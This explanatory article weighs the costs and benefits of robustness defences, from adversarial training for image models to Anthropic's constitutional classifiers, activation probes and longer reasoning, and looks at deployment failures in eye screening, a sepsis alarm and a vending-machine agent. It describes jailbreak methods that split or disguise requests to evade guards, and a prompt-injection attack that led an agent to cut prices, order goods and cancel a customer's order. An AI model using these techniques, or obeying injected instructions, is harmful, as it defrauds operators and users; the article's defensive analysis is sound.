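Suppose a company uses an image model to check 10 million photographed cheques a year. The numbers here are illustrative. One cheque in 10,000 is an attack, or 1,000 a year, and each successful attack costs the company $2,000. If adversarial training lowers the attack success rate from 80% to 30%, it prevents 500 successful attacks and saves $1 million a year.

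The cost has three parts:

1. An ordinary training run costs $10,000, and the company retrains four times a year. At nine times the computation, each run costs $80,000 more, or $320,000 a year.
2. Extra staff and testing cost $300,000.
3. Clean accuracy falls by two points. This adds about 200,000 ordinary mistakes, which cost $5 each to correct by hand, or $1 million in total.

The total cost is $1.62 million, so the technique loses money. Computation accounts for a fifth of the cost, and lost accuracy for more than three-fifths.

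| Situation | Attacks a year | Loss per success | Loss prevented | Cost of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | $2,000 | $1.0 million | $1.62 million |
| Accuracy falls by only half a point | 1,000 | $2,000 | $1.0 million | $0.87 million |
| Registration stops 90% of attacks | 100 | $2,000 | $0.1 million | $1.62 million |
| Registration, but much larger cheques | 100 | $50,000 | $2.5 million | $1.62 million |

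The third row illustrates Raff and colleagues' argument. Registration alone prevents 720 successful attacks, which would have cost the company $1.44 million, and so few remain that adversarial training is hardly worth considering. In the fourth row, each successful attack costs so much that the company should probably use both.

The other techniques need to prevent far fewer mistakes to break even. AugMix triples the computation for training, which adds $80,000 a year, so it has to prevent 16,000 ordinary mistakes, or 0.16% of all predictions. If 2% of the photographs are badly blurred, the error rate on those has to fall by eight percentage points, about as much as AugMix achieved on the usual ImageNet corruptions. An ensemble of five adds $160,000 for training and, at a tenth of a cent per prediction, $40,000 for serving. To break even, it has to lower the overall error rate by 0.4 points.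 These estimates leave out staff time, but they help explain why a team might adopt augmentation or an ensemble and still reject adversarial training.

The hardest number to find is the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose the company has experts examine 3,000 random cheques and they find no attacks. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, ten times the rate in the example. At that rate, adversarial training would prevent $10 million in losses and easily pay for itself. To rule out a rate above 0.01%, the experts would have to examine about 30,000 cheques and find no attacks, assuming they could recognise the attacks they saw.

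## Why do developers also guard language models from outside?

A language model trained to refuse harmful requests still answers some of them when a jailbreak disguises what the user wants. Developers therefore add a separate classifier that reads the conversation and stops harmful exchanges. They can retrain it without changing the main model, but it takes computation on every query and blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic's first published system of this kind added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Its successor adds about 1%, mainly because it reuses signals the main model has already computed. Developers can also let the model reason longer before it answers, which may take far more computation.

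### Training a guard from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe Anthropic's first system. In early experiments, they fine-tuned a model on attacks that had worked, but the lessons didn't reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. They built a guard instead:

1. The team writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless topics.
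2. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each topic.
3. Programs translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples, which is a form of data augmentation.
4. The team fine-tunes two language models on the results. One checks prompts, and the other checks answers.

The second classifier scores the answer after every token, so the system can cut it off partway through. When a new kind of attack appears, the team can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the guard. In *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), OpenAI gives the same reason for its own monitors, writing that they "can be updated rapidly" to block new attacks.

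The list of harmless topics is as important as the list of harmful ones. Adding examples from it improved robustness by over 40% with the limit on false alarms held fixed. Without those examples, the classifier flags ordinary chemistry as weapons chemistry, so engineers have to make it less sensitive, and more attacks get through.

A guard can easily be too strict. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and paid $95,000 in rewards. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. One apparent success came from a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so developers have to test the surrounding software too.

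### Where the 23.7% comes from

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, these lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

The team estimated the extra computation from token counts and Anthropic's prices. The average query had about 19,300 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the basis for both classifiers, cost $0.80 per million input tokens. Each query therefore cost about 6.7 cents for the main model and 1.6 cents for the classifiers, an increase of about 24%, which almost exactly matches the published figure.

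The prompt classifier accounts for 97% of the guard's overhead because prompts were much longer than answers. With a 500-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer, the same guard would add only about 6%. The 23.7% overhead is specific to Anthropic's traffic in early 2025, so another company's could be quite different.

Wrong refusals mostly affect people with legitimate questions close to the forbidden topic. The main model refused 3.6% of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, and the guard blocked another 3.4%. The guard wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A chemist could therefore find the system very frustrating even though the average user would hardly notice it. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes but need more computation.

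### The second system

Attackers later found ways around the first design by splitting up a request or disguising the answer, so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. This caught more attacks but took 50% more computation. They then reduced the computation with a cascade, whose lightweight first stage passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. A flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage.

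The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Guard | Computation relative to the earlier design | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
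| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is relative to the earlier classifier system, not to the main model. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead on the main model at roughly 1% if the guard ran on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The trial in December 2025 used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which takes less computation to run. The percentage was probably higher there, because checking a flagged exchange takes the same computation whichever model wrote the answer.

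Published figures also differ between versions of the paper. The abstract of the ICLR conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the two-stage cascade without a probe as the production system, so it reports a refusal rate of 0.036%.

Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from a guard with different rules. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the earlier design in the table, and adding the probe raised them slightly.

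The security results are encouraging but uncertain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If they had found vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the two-stage cascade, they would still have had about a 48% chance of finding one or none, so the result doesn't establish that the probe made the system safer. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, though experts outside the reward programme found some for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

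### Why a probe is almost free

An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations for one token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Each activation needs one multiplication and one addition, so a probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, FLOPs per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion FLOPs per token, about 21,000 times as many. The probe needs so few because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed.

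A short calculation shows what this does to the cascade. Let one check by the larger classifier cost 1 unit. The first-stage classifier in the cascade without a probe costs about a third as much and checks everything, and about 10% of exchanges go on to the larger one. The average cost per exchange is

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units

The first stage accounts for about 77% of this. A probe reduces that part to almost nothing, and in the December trial it passed on only 5.5% of traffic:

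0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units

That is about an eighth of the previous cost, which matches the measured saving.

The probe also improves the second check. For flagged exchanges, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. This is an ensemble of two, but the probe's score is already available, so the team doesn't have to run a second classifier. On a fixed set of about 7,000 test exchanges, the probe and a small classifier together caught more jailbreaks than either did alone. They also did better than a pair of external classifiers, which shared more mistakes because their scores were more alike.

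Each example used to train the probe had one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins with harmless text. Ordinary training would teach the probe to score that text as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight to the passages with the highest scores. Both changes lowered the success rate of attacks.

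A team can use an external classifier with the next version of the main model because the classifier reads text. A probe depends on one model's activations, so the team must retrain it whenever those activations change.

### Probes can fail on long prompts

Google's experience suggests that probes need as much attention to distribution shift as any other classifier. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They note that checking every query with a comparably capable language model could double the cost of the service. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars were wide.

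Most of the probes were trained on short prompts, and some failed badly on long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. "Rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that another model disguised as part of a story.

| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
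| Probe, learned weighting of tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Same, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Probe, highest single tokens | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Averaging scores over the whole prompt fails because a short harmful request hardly changes the mean of several hundred thousand scores. Taking the highest single scores causes false alarms, since a very long harmless prompt is likely to contain a few misleading tokens. Averaging over windows of ten tokens and then taking the highest average avoids both problems.

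Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The better design worked nearly as well without that expense, but it did little against rewritten attacks. The researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has still used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, where a cheap, imperfect check can be worth having alongside others.

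### More reasoning per query

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this made attacks less successful on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it give a different answer. As the model reasoned longer, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero.

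The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. Extra reasoning also tends to improve ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training usually makes image models' ordinary answers worse. A company that already pays for long reasoning may therefore get some robustness at no extra cost.

Longer reasoning helped much less when it was unclear whether a request broke a safety policy. Attackers often still found wording that made an answer seem acceptable. Longer reasoning also helped little against altered images. McDonald and colleagues report that the success rate of one set of image attacks fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning tested.

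Longer reasoning can make a model less safe if attackers can read it. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found that smaller open models also became more robust with more reasoning when it was hidden, but consistently less robust when it was visible. One likely reason is that a longer text has more chances to reveal something harmful. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one harmful disclosure would be about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

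### Reasoning helps more after adversarial training

McDonald and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input. In one example, a model without adversarial training described an altered picture of a water bird as a person swimming. A second model, given that description, answered incorrectly however long it reasoned. It named the bird correctly only when it reasoned at length about a description from the most robust model.

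The team compared three similar models that read both pictures and text. In the first test, an attacker altered a picture step by step while the model was prompted to trust an accurate written description over the picture. The team repeated the description as a crude way to use more computation. In the second test, the models classified 200 attacked pictures with or without written reasoning.

| Adversarial training | Attack steps needed, no defensive text | Attack steps needed, description repeated five times | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
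|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The first test gives the clearer support. Extra computation added about one step to the attacker's work against the untrained model and 38 against the most robust one. The accuracy gains in the second test were closer together, at 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points. That test used 200 pictures, so the gap between the first two gains is only six pictures, which could easily be chance.

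A reasoning model with 20 billion weights showed the same pattern. Thousands of tokens of reasoning helped it substantially only after the team had adversarially trained the part that processes pictures. The evidence comes mostly from small models and image attacks, so it may not apply to jailbreaks in text. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, as it usually does. Without reasoning, the model that had not been adversarially trained classified 69.5% of them correctly, compared with about 62% for the two that had.

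### Paying once or paying per query

The cheapest option depends largely on how much a company spends on answering queries. Suppose adversarial training costs $5 million per model and the company releases two models a year. Suppose also that reasoning makes up half the cost of answering queries, so doubling the reasoning raises that cost by 50%. These figures are illustrative, except for the overheads of the two guards, which are Anthropic's.

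| Defence | Added cost if queries cost $10 million a year | Added cost if queries cost $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $10 million | $10 million |
| First Anthropic guard, 23.7% | $2.4 million | $237 million |
| Second Anthropic guard, about 1% | $0.1 million | $10 million |
| Twice as much reasoning | $5 million | $500 million |

For a small service, either guard would cost less than adversarial training. At the larger scale, the first costs far more and the second about the same. A company could limit the cost of reasoning by using more of it only on risky queries, such as those a probe flags.

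The table leaves out the cost of building and testing the guards, which the company pays mostly in advance. It also leaves out the harm done by refusals, which grows with traffic. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with 10 million queries a day would refuse 5,000 of them. Some of those refusals would be correct, but if nearly all users are honest, most would probably be mistakes.

A guard also covers only the topics in its rules. Anthropic's first system checked for content about chemical weapons and did not block requests for help with a bank robbery. Each new topic brings more borderline questions, so a guard against every kind of misuse would probably refuse more harmless requests than these figures suggest. Developers therefore still train the main model to resist attacks, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, and use guards where a single detailed answer could do serious harm.

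## How far does laboratory robustness carry over to real use?

Laboratory robustness carries over only partly to real use, and how much depends on what changes. Techniques that greatly improve an image classifier's performance on artificially corrupted pictures barely improve it on a new set of ordinary photographs, but some of them help a great deal with tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital. A model's resistance to known attacks is a poor guide to how well it will resist a new attacker. Deployed systems also fail for reasons that have little to do with training, as happened with eye screening in Thai clinics and a widely used sepsis alarm.

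### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

A model that is better on ordinary pictures is usually better on shifted ones too, so a higher score under shift doesn't prove that a technique made the model robust. Taori and colleagues therefore measure only the excess, which they call effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(clean accuracy)

Here β is the accuracy under shift that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy typically reach. The team found it by plotting 78 ordinary ImageNet models and fitting a line, which Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, write as

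β(x) = σ( w × logit(x) + b )

The values of w and b come from the fit. The logit, ln(x / (1 − x)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and σ reverses the transformation. On the logit scale, a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is much larger than a rise from 50% to 51%.

The most accurate network in the study, an EfficientNet-L2 trained with 300 million extra images, had a clean accuracy of 88.3%. An ordinary network with that clean accuracy would score 79.7% on the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues gathered. This one scored 80.8%, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 63.3%, about 0.8 points below its predicted accuracy. The two networks are 17.5 points apart on the new test set, but only 1.9 of those points are effective robustness, and the difference in clean accuracy would predict the rest.

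*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the term in a second sense, to mean accuracy on shifted data divided by accuracy on clean data, which gives 0.91 for the EfficientNet and 0.83 for the ResNet-50. That ratio rises with a model's accuracy as well as its robustness, so figures from the two definitions can't be compared.

A technique can also score well on effective robustness by making a model worse. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of 0.5 points, but its clean accuracy was only 62.4%. A line through the two networks above gives it an accuracy of roughly 50% on the new test set, about 13 points below the ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues call the difference from the ordinary model relative robustness, and they count a technique as useful only if both measures are positive.

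### New photographs of the same objects

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. These are some of their ResNet-50s, with effective robustness measured on the new test set:

| ResNet-50 with | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted pictures | Effective robustness, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 48.2% | −0.5 |
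| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4% | 32.4% | 0.5 |
| About a billion extra pictures from Instagram | 81.2% | 54.0% | 1.4 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by almost 17 points and effective robustness by 0.7 points. Across the models with some special training, effective robustness to corruption had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on the new test set, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. For effective robustness to attacks, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.05.

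Training on more data was the main exception, though it didn't always help. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.2. Training on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness. The variety of the data may matter more than the amount, but the study doesn't establish this.

Robustness techniques do show a benefit on some natural shifts. On drawings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet objects, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had 10.2 points of effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what its score on standard images predicts. One adversarially trained network had 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. On one video collection, where models are scored on their worst answer among nearly identical frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7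 points of effective robustness. This may be because neighbouring frames differ by small changes, much as attacked pictures differ from their originals. But ordinary ResNet-50s were 8.5 points more accurate on those frames.

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Among networks more accurate than that one, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. AdvProp gained 7.0 points on ImageNet-A and 0.7 points in ImageNet accuracy. At that rate, the gain in ImageNet accuracy would account for at least 5.6 of the 7.0 points.

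None of the models was trained with group DRO, because the team knew of no public ImageNet models trained that way. Abe and colleagues later found the same pattern for ensembles.

### Why a second large study was more hopeful

Wiles and colleagues found real gains from some of their 19 methods. They built three kinds of shift from six collections of pictures:

- Two attributes go together in training but not in use, as when most of the hearts are red.
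- Some values of an attribute are rare in training and common in use.
- Some values never appear in training at all.

Pretraining on ImageNet helped most consistently when some attribute values were rare in the training data, and was one of the best methods when they were missing. For misleading correlations, the best method was a generator that learned to change one attribute of a picture, such as the colour of a shape. No method was best in every case. Pretraining often failed to help on tissue slides and wildlife photographs, the two realistic collections. Random colour changes were essential on two sets of artificial objects, where colour was what shifted, but harmful on tissue slides. Ready-made augmentation also did poorly on small training sets, where teams are most likely to want it.

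Wiles and colleagues disagree with Taori and colleagues partly because they measure improvement differently. Suppose a technique raises clean accuracy from 80% to 85% and accuracy under shift from 60% to 68%. Wiles and colleagues compare each method with a baseline ResNet, so they would record a relative improvement of 13%. If ordinary models with 85% clean accuracy also reach 68% under shift, Taori and colleagues would record no improvement. The 68% is the relevant figure for choosing a model to deploy, while Taori and colleagues' measure is more useful for testing whether a technique adds robustness beyond that of a better ordinary model.

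The shifts also differ. Wiles and colleagues chose which attribute to change, so they could check whether an augmentation covered it, but nobody can say exactly what changed between the two ImageNet test sets. The studies agree more than their summaries suggest, because pretraining is a way of adding varied data, and adding varied data also helped most in the ImageNet study.

Liu and colleagues show how much results can depend on whether a technique suits the distribution shift. The table gives accuracy for the lowest-scoring group in Waterbirds, the lowest-scoring region in a set of satellite images, and tissue slides from a hospital not included in the training data.

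| Training | Birds | Satellite pictures | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 34.8% | 70.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 30.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | 82.6% | 36.8% | 91.8% |

Group DRO did best of the three methods on the bird dataset, where it corrects for a misleading background, and worst on the other two datasets. Its shortfall on the slides is well within the variation between runs, but Mixup's 21-point gain is not. Reweighting slides from known hospitals can't show a model what slides from an unknown hospital look like. In the satellite dataset, Africa had only 1,582 training images, compared with Europe's 34,816, and giving the African images more weight doesn't add new ones.

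With some starting networks, the choice of technique hardly matters. When Liu and colleagues started from a network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, all five methods they compared scored between 93.7% and 94.7% on the slides.

### Newer models

Many newer classifiers start from a model like CLIP, which learned from about 400 million captioned pictures. Such models do well on ImageNet tests whose pictures differ from the training data, but Singh and colleagues found that this advantage doesn't always hold on other datasets. With few labelled examples of wildlife or tissue slides, networks pretrained on ImageNet alone could do better. Several methods improved robustness on the slides when trained on all 302,436 pictures, but stopped helping when trained on only about 3,000 or 15,000.

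Fine-tuning can itself undo robustness that a pretrained model already had. A method called WiSE-FT limits the damage by averaging the weights before and after:

final weights = (1 − α) × pretrained weights + α × fine-tuned weights

Singh and colleagues averaged the original and fine-tuned weights equally (α = 0.5). With CLIP, this was the only method that still helped on the slides when examples were scarce. Like other weight averaging, it adds no computation per query, as *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) notes. A team that has fine-tuned a model already has both sets of weights.

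Newer comparisons still find no general-purpose robustness. *CNS-Bench* (2025) varies the strength of each shift gradually and finds that the differences between models depend on both the shift and its strength. Larger models were more robust, partly because their clean accuracy was higher. But clean accuracy doesn't fully determine robustness, since ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was less robust than the transformer DeiT3 despite having higher clean accuracy.

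Calibration has improved more clearly. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation image models had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted pictures than on clean ones, while older models became more overconfident on the corrupted ones. This weakens one of the better arguments for ensembles, because Ovadia and colleagues tested them on the older kind of network.

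Robotics is at an earlier stage. According to *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), the LIBERO robot benchmark originally tested robots in conditions close to those used in training, so a high score is weak evidence of how a robot will perform in other settings. The new version separates changes made before a task begins from changes made during it. A robot might cope with a cup in an unusual place but fail when someone moves the cup halfway through the task.

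### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease matched specialists in laboratory tests, with over 90% sensitivity and specificity. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported that when nurses used it in 11 Thai clinics, it rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs from the first six months. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, and the system rejected pictures with slight blur or a dark patch. Patients with rejected pictures then had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Slow internet connections made queues longer.

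Augmentation is the most plausible remedy of the four techniques. Training on darkened and blurred photographs might have let the system safely grade more photographs with those flaws, and an ensemble's confidence could have helped identify which ones were safe to grade. Group DRO might have helped a little if the developers had labelled photographs by clinic. Adversarial training would have been irrelevant, because nobody was attacking the system. But some photographs are too dark to show the disease, and the developers deliberately kept the system from guessing about those for safety.

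Better photographs would have helped more than better accuracy. If the system was right on 90% of the pictures it graded, perfect accuracy would have corrected about 145 answers, but it gave no answer for about 390 pictures. Later evidence suggests that the model worked well outside the laboratory. In a 2022 study of 7,651 Thai patients, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found it 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and it caught more cases than the retina specialists (91.4% against 84.8%).

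### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Such models are commonly scored by the chance that they rank a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

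At the alert level studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven in eight alerts were false. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so there were 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Some of this looks like distribution shift. Epic had developed the model on records from three health systems, and patients and record-keeping differ between hospitals. Group DRO with hospitals as the groups might have helped if there had been data from enough of them. An ensemble would have kept any mistake that all its members shared. Augmentation could have simulated missing test results, but it could hardly have simulated a hospital's practices. Adversarial training is meant for deliberate attacks, and nobody was attacking the model.

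The deeper fault was probably that the model had learned to recognise patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, which it could do because its inputs included orders for antibiotics. In a later Michigan study, from 2024, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time over whole hospital stays, 62% when the researchers used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Making such a model robust would mostly have preserved its ability to identify cases that doctors already suspected. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, changed the definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients.

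### The vending-machine agent

The third case was a deliberate but friendly attack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, with an agent called Vendy managing stock and prices. *GPT-Red* describes how OpenAI's attacking model received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which actions each message triggered. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, having the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

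Of the four techniques, only adversarial training would plausibly have helped. After GPT-5.6 Sol trained on GPT-Red's attacks, very few of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against it. OpenAI doesn't name the model behind Vendy, so outsiders can't tell whether it had such training. Training on reworded versions of ordinary customer messages would probably not have prepared it for an attacker that rehearses its attacks. Having several copies of the agent vote on each action would probably not have helped either, because they would all have read the same malicious message.

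Ordinary software rules would have been a more reliable defence. The system already had a minimum price, and the attacker used it. Three rules would have blocked all three goals even if the agent treated everything it read as true: a minimum price tied to what the item cost, a person's approval for orders above $50, and a restriction that only the buyer can cancel an order. These rules might annoy customers a little, but they need no training run. OpenAI says new safeguards are in testing.

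### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

If a defence stops 95% of 1,000 recorded attacks, an attacker who tries them all will find the 50 that work and can keep using those. The 5% failure rate applies to an attacker who picks attacks at random and doesn't learn which ones work.

A robustness score therefore depends partly on the tester's skill. OpenAI reports that human testers succeeded in 13% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the same scenarios. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each of 12 recent defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, though the original tests had found almost no failures.

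Ehghaghi and colleagues also object to counting attempts as if they all took equal effort. If one model writes a defamatory article at the first request and another only at the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts gives both a 100% attack success rate. The team instead adds up the FLOPs an attacker uses, including those of any helper model, and records the average per request at the point when half of the harmful requests have succeeded.

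They compared three attacks on 200 requests, with up to ten steps each. The first puts a request in a randomly chosen, ready-made disguise, such as role play. The second has another language model rewrite the request after each refusal. The third is GCG, the token search that Howe and colleagues used. Each table cell shows the success rate after ten steps, followed by the computation needed for 50% success, in trillions of FLOPs.

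| Model | Ready-made disguises | Rewriting | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 99%; 8.2 | 99%; 15.5 | 99%; 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 94%; 22.8 | 97%; 38.9 | 73%; 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 86%; 21.2 | 98%; 31.3 | 36%; not reached |
| Same, with safety training | 83%; 24.5 | 75%; 44.8 | 67%; 189.0 |

A developer who tested only with GCG would conclude that the larger Qwen2.5 model cost 20 times as much to break as the smaller one. With ready-made disguises it cost only 2.8 times as much, and an attacker can choose the cheaper method. Running the disguises against all 200 requests took half an hour to an hour on one processor, so at an assumed $2 an hour, each request cost the attacker a cent or less.

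In the last two rows, a defence aimed at one kind of attack left the model more vulnerable to another. The safety training used harmful requests in natural language, and it reduced the success of rewriting from 98% to 75%. But the success of GCG, which adds strings of tokens that nobody would write, rose from 36% to 67%. Further training can also weaken a defence. In Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, disguised requests succeeded 50% of the time after the first stage of fine-tuning and 90% after the last, which produces the version developers normally release.

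None of these attacks was tailored to a particular defence, so a determined attacker might need less computation than the table shows. The models are also small, and another language model judged which attacks had succeeded. The figures are better for comparing attacks than for estimating what it takes to break a commercial product.

### Three sources of the gap

Skipped robustness techniques explain anywhere from most to almost none of the gap between laboratory and real-use accuracy. A team that trained an ordinary network on tissue slides would have gained about 21 points of accuracy from Mixup, with almost no extra computation. On the new ImageNet test set, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 12.8 points, and by the rough line used earlier, DeepAugment and AugMix together would have recovered less than one point. Practitioners' reasons for skipping adversarial training therefore matter a good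 deal for an agent that reads strangers' messages, but hardly at all for a classifier used with a new camera.

Techniques aimed at the wrong change can leave a team worse off than using none, because the team spends resources on them and believes the problem is solved. Group DRO on the satellite pictures, colour changes on tissue slides and the safety training that made GCG more effective are all examples. A few hundred labelled examples from the place of use would often reveal the mismatch before deployment. Collecting them takes fewer resources than searching over methods for natural shifts, but it isn't enough for attacks, because the examples that matter don't exist until someone tries to break the model.

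The easiest way to recognise a failure outside the model is to ask whether it would still happen if the model did its assigned task perfectly. The Thai clinics would still have had photographs too dark for anyone to read. A perfect version of Epic's original model would still have raised many of its alarms after doctors had begun treatment, because it had partly learned to recognise their suspicion. Vendy is different because an agent that ignored every malicious instruction would have kept its prices. In such a case, a team can either make the model harder to fool or give it less power to do damage, and it can check the second by reading the rules that limit the agent.
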